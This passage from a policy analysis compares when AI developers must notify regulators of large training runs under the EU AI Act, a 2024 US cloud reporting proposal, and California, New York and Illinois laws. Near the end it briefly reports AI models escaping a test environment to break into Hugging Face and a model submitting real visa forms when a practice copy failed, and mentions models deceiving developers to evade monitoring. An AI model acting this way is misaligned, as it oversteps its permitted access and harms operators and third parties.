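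| Event | Time of the event in the study | Latest date for the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on compute allocation become final | 3–4 weeks before training | 1–2 weeks before training |
| Developer is reasonably sure of passing the threshold | 1–3 weeks before training | From 1 week before training to 1 week into it |
| Developer commits resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before training | From the first day of training to almost 2 weeks into it |

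A final allocation and a commitment of resources seem to be the same event, and a developer that has allocated its chips should already be fairly sure how large the run will be. Because these dates are so uncertain, an authority that needs notice before training should set its own deadline, such as two weeks before the planned start.

The discrepancy matters less if the authority mainly wants to test the finished model. If it needs four weeks to prepare, any of the three dates would leave enough time, because large runs typically take at least two months. Only an authority that wanted to influence the plan would need the earliest date.

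With the first notice, Erben and colleagues would require evidence that allows the authority to check the estimate:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training, and possibly the network between them if they are in different places
- the expected utilisation in each phase, based on scaling experiments, and the numerical precision of the calculations
- the method of estimation and its assumptions, including the architecture, the size of the dataset and the expected rate of hardware failures
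- the shortest and longest duration the developer considers possible
- a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date

This is much more than the Commission asks for in its guidelines, where a number and a description of the method are enough. Officials could use the completion date to plan when to have testers ready, but the longer list would also expose far more of a company's plans. A reasonable compromise would be to add only the dates and the hardware to the Commission's short notice and request the rest when a figure looks doubtful.

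Even the longer list would do little to settle cases near the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a hardware-based estimate with a model-based one and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as a sign of non-compliance. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP would pass that test even if the hardware-based estimate were 5 × 10^25. The comparison can expose a crude false report, but it would probably miss a developer that understated its figures to stay just below the threshold.

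The study cautions that the first notice it proposes may be of limited use for assessing risk because the model has not been trained yet. The notice is indeed of limited use for judging the model's abilities, but the Commission still learns from it which company is training, on what scale and roughly when the model will be ready. The Commission needs this information to plan its tests.

According to a footnote in the study, the early stage could be more informative if the authority asked developers to predict how the model will perform on later tests and then compared the predictions with the results. Badly wrong predictions would show that a developer did not understand what it was building, and the authority could impose further requirements. However, compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any single task, so the predictions would be least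 reliable for the few dangerous tasks that would interest officials most.

The Act does not require the second and third notices. Developers must still keep technical documentation that includes the computation used and the training time, and the AI Office can ask for it. The Commission also expects developers of models with systemic risk to report proactively. But developers do not have to replace their early estimate with a final figure after any fixed event.

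### Arguing that an untrained model is harmless

Article 52(2) allows a developer to argue, "with its notification", that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The burden of proof is on the developer. The European Commission asks for information about the model's actual or likely abilities, including forecasts of benchmark scores, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the expected use of tools.

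Developers cannot use safeguards to argue that a model presents no systemic risk. If a model is dangerous without its filters, the Commission considers that it still presents such a risk, which the developer then has to manage. This leaves the developer of an untrained model with essentially one argument, that the model will be clearly weaker than the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues expect this to be difficult to show before the model exists, and suggest comparing its architecture and functions with those of existing models.

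Such a comparison could work for some models. If a developer planned a run at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP while its competitors were releasing models trained with ten times as much compute, the Commission would take into account how little the run exceeded the threshold. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as the field advances. The argument would be much weaker for a run that tested a new training method, because the developer would have no close precedent.

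Notifying early has a further disadvantage. Under Article 52(2), any arguments must accompany the notice, and the Act does not explicitly let a developer argue again once it has test results. The reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated on its own initiative. A developer confident that its model will be harmless therefore has a reason to file as late as it can, when it may have results to attach. The Commission could remove this incentive by accepting arguments again after training, together with a fuller notice like the one Erben and colleagues propose.

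Filing arguments doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the developer a draft decision and hears its response. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the class from the moment the developer learns of the decision, and the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially. An unexpectedly strong test result would be such a change for a model that was still in training when the Commission decided.

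### What the Commission can do with a notice

Knowing that a model will meet the condition starts the notice period under Article 52(1), but the duties that come with systemic risk begin only when the model meets it. For an ordinary run, that happens when training passes 10^25 FLOP. From then on, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

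If the Commission discovers a model that its developer should have reported, it can designate the model without a notice, and those duties apply retroactively from the date the model crossed the threshold. The developer may also have to pay a fine for failing to notify the Commission.

Between the notice and the release, the AI Office encourages informal cooperation with developers during training. It has also had formal powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) lists requests for information, access to a model for evaluation, demands for measures to reduce risk, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request that a company restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

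*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Early notice is most useful for these evaluations, because officials who first hear of a model on its release date have no time to test it beforehand. None of the listed powers explicitly allows the Commission to stop a training run. It could demand that a developer reduce a risk during training, but restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's place on the market.

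The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list need not include the date of each notice, so outsiders could not rely on it to check whether developers filed on time.

### Notices and enforcement up to December 2026

Developers that were training a model above the threshold on 2 August 2025, or planning to, had until 16 August to notify the Commission. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so a missing notice for an older model is not necessarily a breach. The Commission could decide on classifications from the start but could not impose fines for the first year.

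There is no public count of notices and no publicly known case of a late or missing one. The European Commission reports only that the AI Office has "received information" and discussed compliance with developers since 2025. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an AI Office official as saying that some smaller companies were forthcoming and larger ones were hesitant to share information. As an example of missing information, the official cited the summary of training data that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish.

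Outsiders can check those summaries, and the results suggest that compliance with the Act is incomplete. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found gaps even for some of the most recent models. Companies that neglect this public duty may also neglect the confidential duty to give notice. But a notice takes much less work than a data summary and reveals less to competitors and copyright holders, so the gaps in summaries are weak evidence that companies also fail to give notice.

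The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies (TIC's en la Web, 2026, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Enforcement still drew criticism in the following weeks, including from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

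The spokesman was answering questions about an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). A notice of training compute would not have helped, because it contains nothing about how a model behaves in tests.

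It is also unclear how far the Act covers such tests. Uuk cites reporting by the *New York Times* that the Act's application to the break-in was uncertain because the Act generally exempts testing before release. But the Commission takes the view that a model's life begins with pre-training and that the duty to report serious incidents extends to serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, which both suggest that the Act does apply. If the exemption prevails, the Commission could learn from a notice that a powerful model was in training but have no right to be told what went wrong before its release.

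The Commission depends partly on other people to find models that developers have not declared. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool through which people who work with developers can report violations. Erben and colleagues had recommended such a channel. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model that it should designate, but the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

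Staffing may be the tighter limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If the median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, there would be more than four models for each member of the current team. Erben and colleagues had advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the limited staff could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But that threshold would miss several models near the frontier.

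The EU has kept the lower figure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has no amendments between Article 50 and Article 56, so the threshold in Article 51 and the notification procedure in Article 52 are unchanged. The package also requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the normal budget procedure. The Commission could still change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act under Article 51(3), but is not known to have done so.

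## The US proposal for cloud providers: reports on foreign customers' training

The EU AI Act and the US proposal of September 2024 both rely on developers to report their own runs. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had instead proposed that cloud providers report the runs of foreign developers that rent American chips. The developers would have no duty to tell the government anything.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, would have implemented two executive orders. President Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. The second, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, called for the reports on AI training. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President power over dealings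 with foreign persons during a declared emergency, so the training reports covered only foreign customers.

The proposal would have required reports from any US person, including American resellers, that rents out computing capacity on which customers can run their own software. It exempted foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Foreign resellers would have reported to the American provider, which would have passed the reports on.

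### A deal that "results or could result" in training

Section 7.308 of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), required a provider to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a "covered transaction". (KYC, or "know your customer", is the banking term for identity checks.) A covered transaction was one by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as in BIS's later proposal for developers, so awareness of a high probability was enough.

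Four examples in the rule show how this would have worked:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions. The provider must report the deal before training has begun.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. It must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company intends to use them to train a large model, even if no particular run has a contract yet.
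- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client. During training, adjustments or new findings about the model's abilities give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions after all. The duty arises in the middle of the run.
- An American company trains a large model for a foreign client in a data centre that belongs to someone else. The company that trains the model must report, and the owner of the building need not.

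None of the examples involves a usage total or a finished run. Passing a compute threshold would have required a report only if it gave the provider its first reason to believe that the customer was training a large model, as could happen when a customer kept extending a small rental. The end of a run would not itself have triggered a report, but a provider that discovered a completed run would still have had to report it. The rule therefore tied reporting to the planning stage, while also covering runs that the provider discovered late.

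The proposal is less clear about how much a provider had to know. Read literally, it required a report whenever a provider knew of a deal that could lead to a large run. Since a provider always knows about its own deals, every big rental to a foreign company would have been reportable, even if the customer only wanted to run a finished model for its users. The example of the computing credits suggests a narrower reading, in which the provider needed some evidence of what the customer intended.

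The proposed rule also did not set a compute threshold. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later and said one might be pre-training compute above a specified quantity. The executive order's provisional figure was 10^26 operations.

### Fifteen days from the deal

The proposal required a provider to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of learning that it had taken place. The definition of a transaction included deals "whether proposed or completed", so a customer's serious enquiry might already have counted. But the deadline ran from a transaction "occurring", which fits a signed contract better. Counting from the signature would also have spared BIS reports about customers who asked for a price but didn't buy.

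The further ahead a customer booked, the earlier BIS would have heard of a run. If a developer signed on 1 March for chips available from 1 June, the report would have been due on 16 March, eleven weeks before training. If the chips were available immediately, the report could have arrived after training began, as it can under the EU's two-week deadline. When a foreign reseller made the deal, BIS might have waited 30 days for the report.

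The first part of the report would have identified the customer, its owners, its means of payment and the internet addresses from which it used the account. The second would have described the training run, including the estimated computation, the expected start and completion dates, the type of chip and the customer's training practices. It would also have covered any thefts of weights or code in the previous four years and how the customer protected the model's weights. BIS could have asked for more information, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer.

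The provider would not have had to file again when training ended. It would have had to correct a report that was inaccurate when filed, but not one that later became outdated. A change to a deal would have required a report only if it brought a deal that had been outside the rule within it. If a customer doubled a run that the provider had already reported, BIS would have learned of it only by asking.

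BIS could also have done little about an alarming report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing explicitly allowed the government to make a provider stop a foreign customer's run because of what the model might do later. The rule would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or prohibit foreign accounts, but only after finding that a person or country was linked to malicious cyber activity. Even then, providers would have had 180 days to comply, although BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that such decisions would take effect after 30. Large runs typically last two to six months, so most would have ended before the 180 days were up.

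### Identity checks on every foreign customer

The training reports were an addition to a much larger scheme. The proposal would have required every provider to maintain a written customer identification programme and to obtain each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and contact information before opening an account. Providers would also have had to verify the customer's identity, find out who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it, keep the records for two years after the account closed, and certify their programmes to BIS every year.

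The training reports needed some check of this kind, because a provider that doesn't know whether its customer is foreign can't know whether it must report. The first part of the report also had to include much the same details that the programme collected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argued that restrictions on China's access to chips through the cloud depend heavily on how well providers check their customers, because Chinese buyers may hide their location or identity.

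But providers could report training without checking every foreign customer. A company that rents chips worth tens of millions of dollars has to negotiate with the provider, which can ask who owns the company before signing. Even under the proposed rule, a provider with an approved scheme against the abuse of its servers could be exempted from the identification requirements, but it would still have to report training.

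BIS's cost estimates also suggest that a narrower scheme would have been much cheaper. Its highest estimate for the whole rule was $171.7 million a year, of which about $144 million was for running and updating the identification programmes and about $15 million was for handling reports from resellers and reports on AI training.

Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed such a scheme a few months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They would apply identity checks only to customers at or near a compute threshold, initially set at the amount used for models such as GPT-4. They say many contracts already state the total compute. For customers who buy more as they go, the provider would monitor usage and complete its checks before those customers reached the threshold.

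A universal programme could still have helped AI oversight by making it easier for providers to notice that several small accounts belonged to the same owner, which a check limited to large customers might miss.

### What a cloud provider can see

In three of the rule's four examples, the American company either had the model's specifications or was training the model itself. A provider that only rents out machines knows much less. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found when they studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024.

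| Type of information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
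| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Provider can't normally inspect it |

The provider's first difficulty is telling whether a customer is training a model, since running a finished one for millions of users also keeps large numbers of chips busy. Egan and Heim would ask customers what they planned to do, but concede that the answer can be hard to verify. The way the chips are connected and used offers some evidence. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to use tens of thousands of closely connected chips at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside world.

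Software can look for such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that real customers use more varied equipment and software than the researchers did. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government, and some customers will disguise their work. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, says providers are technically unable to tell what large rentals are used for. Heim and colleagues think providers probably can for the largest jobs, but their evidence comes from much smaller ones.

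The second difficulty is that utilisation varies. Suppose a foreign customer reserves 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days. At full speed they would perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, a single run would use between 6 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26, so the reservation doesn't show whether the run will pass 10^26. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, whereas the hardware formula with the peak speed above gives about 38,000.

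Once the run has started, a provider can narrow the range using counters in the chips, which record the operations performed, or power consumption, which is a rougher guide. But these measurements come too late for a report based on the contract, so the provider would have to ask the customer for its expected utilisation or report an upper bound.

Third, the provider doesn't know how much compute the customer plans to use in total. The contract limits what the customer can use now, but the customer may buy more next month, and the provider can't see what it rents from other companies. Without a stated total, the provider can only add up the usage so far, so its report comes no earlier than it would if reporting were triggered by crossing the threshold.

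The rule did not explicitly require providers to monitor their customers' computing. Under its definition of knowledge, providers could not deliberately avoid the facts, but a long-standing policy of not inspecting customers' work is hard to treat as deliberate avoidance. A provider that collected detailed measurements might therefore have had to report more than a competitor that collected none. BIS asked commenters to suggest "red flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model. The obvious choice would have been a reservation above a stated size, since every provider has to record reservations for billing.

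### Objections from the cloud industry

BIS received 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many were about the identification programme. Microsoft, for example, asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024).

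The industry's most practical complaint about the training reports was that providers don't have the information. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), signed by eleven trade associations, called the reporting requirements impossible to implement in practice because providers can't readily see their customers' training or security practices. BSA added that contracts and some local laws restrict what providers may look at. BIS had estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which is plausible for details from a billing system but not for a history of security incidents at another company. BIS could have met most of this objection by limiting the form to the customer's identity, the chips, the dates and the estimated compute.

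The more serious objection was legal. The Stored Communications Act prohibits cloud companies from giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies. BSA argued that the government would need a subpoena for the customer's name and payment details in the report, and a court order for the information about training, or a warrant if that information revealed the content of communications. SIIA (2024) also considered the rule inconsistent with the Act, and CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, wrote that the disclosures had to conform to it.

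In its introduction, BIS had responded to earlier comments about data protection only in general terms, writing that it had tried to make the rule consistent with national and international obligations, in that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. This doesn't answer BSA's analysis, and an agency cannot override a statute by regulation. The Act does allow disclosure with the customer's consent, so providers could perhaps have required consent for large rentals, but BSA doubted that any of the Act's exceptions fitted the proposed reports.

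BSA proposed instead that foreign customers report to the US government themselves once they had access to a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, and that the provider only check that they had done so. Heim and colleagues suggest a very similar arrangement, in which the provider asks for proof that the developer has notified the government before supplying the compute. This would avoid most of the legal conflict and direct the questions to the company that can answer them. It would also give foreign developers a strong reason to comply, because they would get no compute without giving notice.

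The drawback is that the government would no longer receive an independent account of the run. A customer could report a smaller run than it planned, and a provider that only checked for a receipt would not notice. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers also compare the customer's declarations with its actual usage and report to the government when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They would extend the arrangement to American developers, whose reports to BIS nobody was going to verify. They also recommend outside scrutiny where the provider and the developer belong to the same company or have close financial ties, because both would profit from a false report.

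The last objections concerned foreign competition. NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, warned that the rule could constrain AI development and favour foreign competitors. CCIA and its co-signatories expected the rule to undermine trust in American cloud services and asked BIS to limit the training reports to customers from "countries of concern". BSA proposed that developers report to their home governments, which would share the information.

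Egan and Heim accept that customers might move to less regulated countries if the United States acted alone, so they recommend international agreements. But they expect the burden to be small because a compute threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. The universal identity checks probably carried the greatest risk of losing business, since an ordinary customer can easily rent servers elsewhere, while a developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has far fewer alternatives.

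Limiting the reports to countries of concern would have reduced friction with allies but made evasion easier. A Chinese company could rent through a firm registered in an allied country, and the provider would not know it had to report until it discovered the connection. Reports to home governments would avoid part of this problem if those governments had similar rules. For example, a European developer that rented American chips to train a model it planned to sell in the EU would now have to notify the European Commission if the run was going to pass 10^25 FLOP.

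Egan and Heim also argue against a complete ban on Chinese access to advanced chips through the cloud, which members of Congress had proposed in 2023. They argue that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip, and that a ban would push Chinese companies towards suppliers the United States cannot observe. This is a good reason to prefer oversight to a ban only if someone has the authority to cut the customer off in time.

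### No final rule by 2026

Akin expected BIS to issue a final rule, but none is known to have followed. AGORA still lists the rule as proposed, and its entry in FR Tracker, a database of federal rules, shows no final version (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect Trump's 2021 order, so a future version of the rule could keep the identity checks and drop the training reports. As of December 2026, American cloud providers have no duty under this proposal to report a foreign customer's training run.

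Later federal measures on remote access to chips have been export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable models. A provider was to ask whether a customer intended to export a model if the provider's help with training created a substantial risk that the weights would leave the country (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

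In separate guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies about supplying chips or support when they have "knowledge" that these will help to train AI models for parties headquartered in China and certain other countries. The guidance uses the same standard of knowledge as the cloud proposal, but a company that knows of such training may need a licence or have to refuse the work. It does not have to report the run, so the government may never learn of a customer that the company turns away.

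## California, New York and Illinois: duties that deliver information after training

No federal rule in force requires a company to report a planned training run, so the American duties on large runs come from the states. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws. Starting a large run can bring a company under any of the three laws, but most information about a model reaches the state and the public only when the company releases the model.

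### Starting a run is enough, but planning one is not

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers". A company becomes one if it "has trained, or initiated the training of," a broadly trained, general-purpose model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it.

A company that plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP therefore falls under the law on the first day of training, when it has used almost none of that compute. If it has approved the budget and reserved the chips but starts training next month, the law doesn't cover it until then, unless it is already covered because of an earlier model. BIS's proposed rule and the EU AI Act both apply earlier, when a company plans to pass the threshold or knows that it will.

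SB 53 doesn't define intent. If a company starts a run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later decides to extend it past the threshold, the law presumably covers the company from the day of that decision. A company presumably stops being covered if it cancels a larger run early.

The definition of a frontier model is less clear about timing. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, the same past tense that caused difficulty in the US executive order. Incident reports and risk summaries concern a developer's frontier models, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to provide either for a model whose training has used only half that many operations. But the definition of a developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model, which makes little sense if a model can't count as a frontier model until its training is nearly over. An unfinished model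 should therefore count if its developer intends to pass the threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect them. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold and have lighter duties, with no civil penalties for neglecting them.

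A developer already covered by SB 53 has nothing new to file when it starts another training run. A large company that starts its first covered run must publish a safety framework, which would show outsiders that the run had begun. But the law sets no deadline for the first framework, so outsiders could learn of the run late.

### What the state and the public learn, and when

| Information | Who must provide it | When it is due | Who receives it |
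|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | While the company is under the law; yearly review; changes within 30 days | The public |
| Release report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
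| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Anonymised overview of incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and Governor |

None of these dates depends on when training starts, when the run crosses the threshold or when it ends. The release report comes closest to reporting at completion, but the developer decides how long to wait between finishing a model and releasing it. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or testing doesn't count as a release, so independent testers may work with it for months before the public learns it exists.

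Every frontier developer's release report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

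The list does not include training compute, although the developer has a final figure by then. This makes the threshold hard to enforce, because a developer that considers its model just below 10^26 FLOP publishes no report under SB 53, and the state has no figure to check. California could fix this by asking for the same short estimate that the European Commission requires, ideally also for models somewhat below the threshold.

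The framework covers more of the period before release. Large developers must use it to describe how they test for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and manage the risks of using their models internally, and they must then follow it. A company that left a half-trained model's weights unprotected, contrary to its framework, would break the law months before any report on that model was due. SB 53 thus regulates how companies behave during training but gives the state little information to detect violations.

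Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this criticism of the whole law, finding no systematic way to verify compliance and expecting enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* is more favourable, describing yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as "a continuous feedback loop". Although the loop is continuous for the company as a whole, it has a gap for any single training run, from the first day until the model enters internal use or reaches the market, unless a serious incident occurs.

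### Models in use before release

Developers can use a new model internally long before they sell it, and they may never sell it. The quarterly summaries are meant for this situation. They are the only regular documents from which the state might learn about a model that a company keeps to itself. California's rules are broader than the EU's here, since the AI Act probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

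The summaries have several weaknesses as a way to warn the state. A developer has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state gets this information only if the developer has made one. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses such risks, which should ensure that it makes some assessments, but it decides how often and how thoroughly. It can also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, in writing, and it doesn't need the Office's agreement.

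Even on the standard schedule, a model that enters internal use just after one summary could run for almost three months before the next, which is a long time if it is helping to build its successor. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that California will have to respond to the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates AI research and its abilities may grow very quickly. Most of that growth could happen inside a company, between two summaries and before any release report.

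SB 53 protects some employees who warn the Attorney General or a federal authority, and they can do so at any time, including during a training run. They must be responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Starting a very large run is neither a violation nor, in itself, evidence of danger, so the protection does little for an employee who only wants to tell the state that one has begun.

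Developers could also have to report incidents before release, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model during training and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty to tell the Office. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

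Two episodes in 2026 fell outside this definition. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, considers this a mistake. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and happened while the models were taking part in a security test.

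In the other episode, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. Nothing Hoefer describes would have required a report under SB 53.

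After that disclosure, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it began designing a disclosure process. Such a broad duty would inform officials much sooner than a release report, but it would depend on the developer noticing the incident, and officials would still learn about the model only after it had caused trouble. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

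### Different dates in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Skadden, 2026). The three laws differ in timing as follows.

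| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Company comes under the law | Start of a run intended to pass 10^26 | Same as California | Start of a run; no mention of intended compute |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
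| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or as the developer sets | Three months, or as the state agrees | Three months, or as the state agrees |
| Statement identifying the company | None | Before developing a model; renewed every two years | Before developing a model; renewed yearly |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the wording about intent, which could matter to a company training its first large model. The Act applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Read strictly, this could cover a company only once its run passes 10^26 FLOP. Coverage in Illinois would then depend on crossing the threshold, while coverage in California and New York depends on the planned size of the run.

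Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits. The Act sets no separate start date for release reports, so developers appear to owe them from 2027, a year before the frameworks whose results large developers are supposed to summarise in them.

The duty to file a statement identifying the company most resembles notice before training. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, and Illinois has the same rule. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about individual runs. One filing covers every run until the company has to renew it.

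A newcomer also can't breach the rule while planning a run, because it only becomes a frontier developer when training begins. A company that trains its models elsewhere may not need to file a statement until it offers a model in New York. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is negligible compared with the cost of a run that takes tens of millions of dollars.

Both states could still turn the statement into a planning notice, because companies must include all the information the responsible office requires and renew the statement whenever that information materially changes. If New York's office asked for the expected compute and start date of runs planned for the next six months, the renewal rule would also require companies to report major changes of plan, which BIS's quarterly calendar would have missed. New York's office has explicit power to consider further reporting requirements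 that help safety and transparency. Developers would probably object that a form meant to identify companies should not require their training plans, and a court might agree.

### SB 1047 and duties before training

California had come close to regulating the period before training in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, also written by Wiener. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing to train, along with some expensive modifications of such models. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the Attorney General. The state would therefore have received a document before the run began,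 though the bill didn't call it a notice of training.

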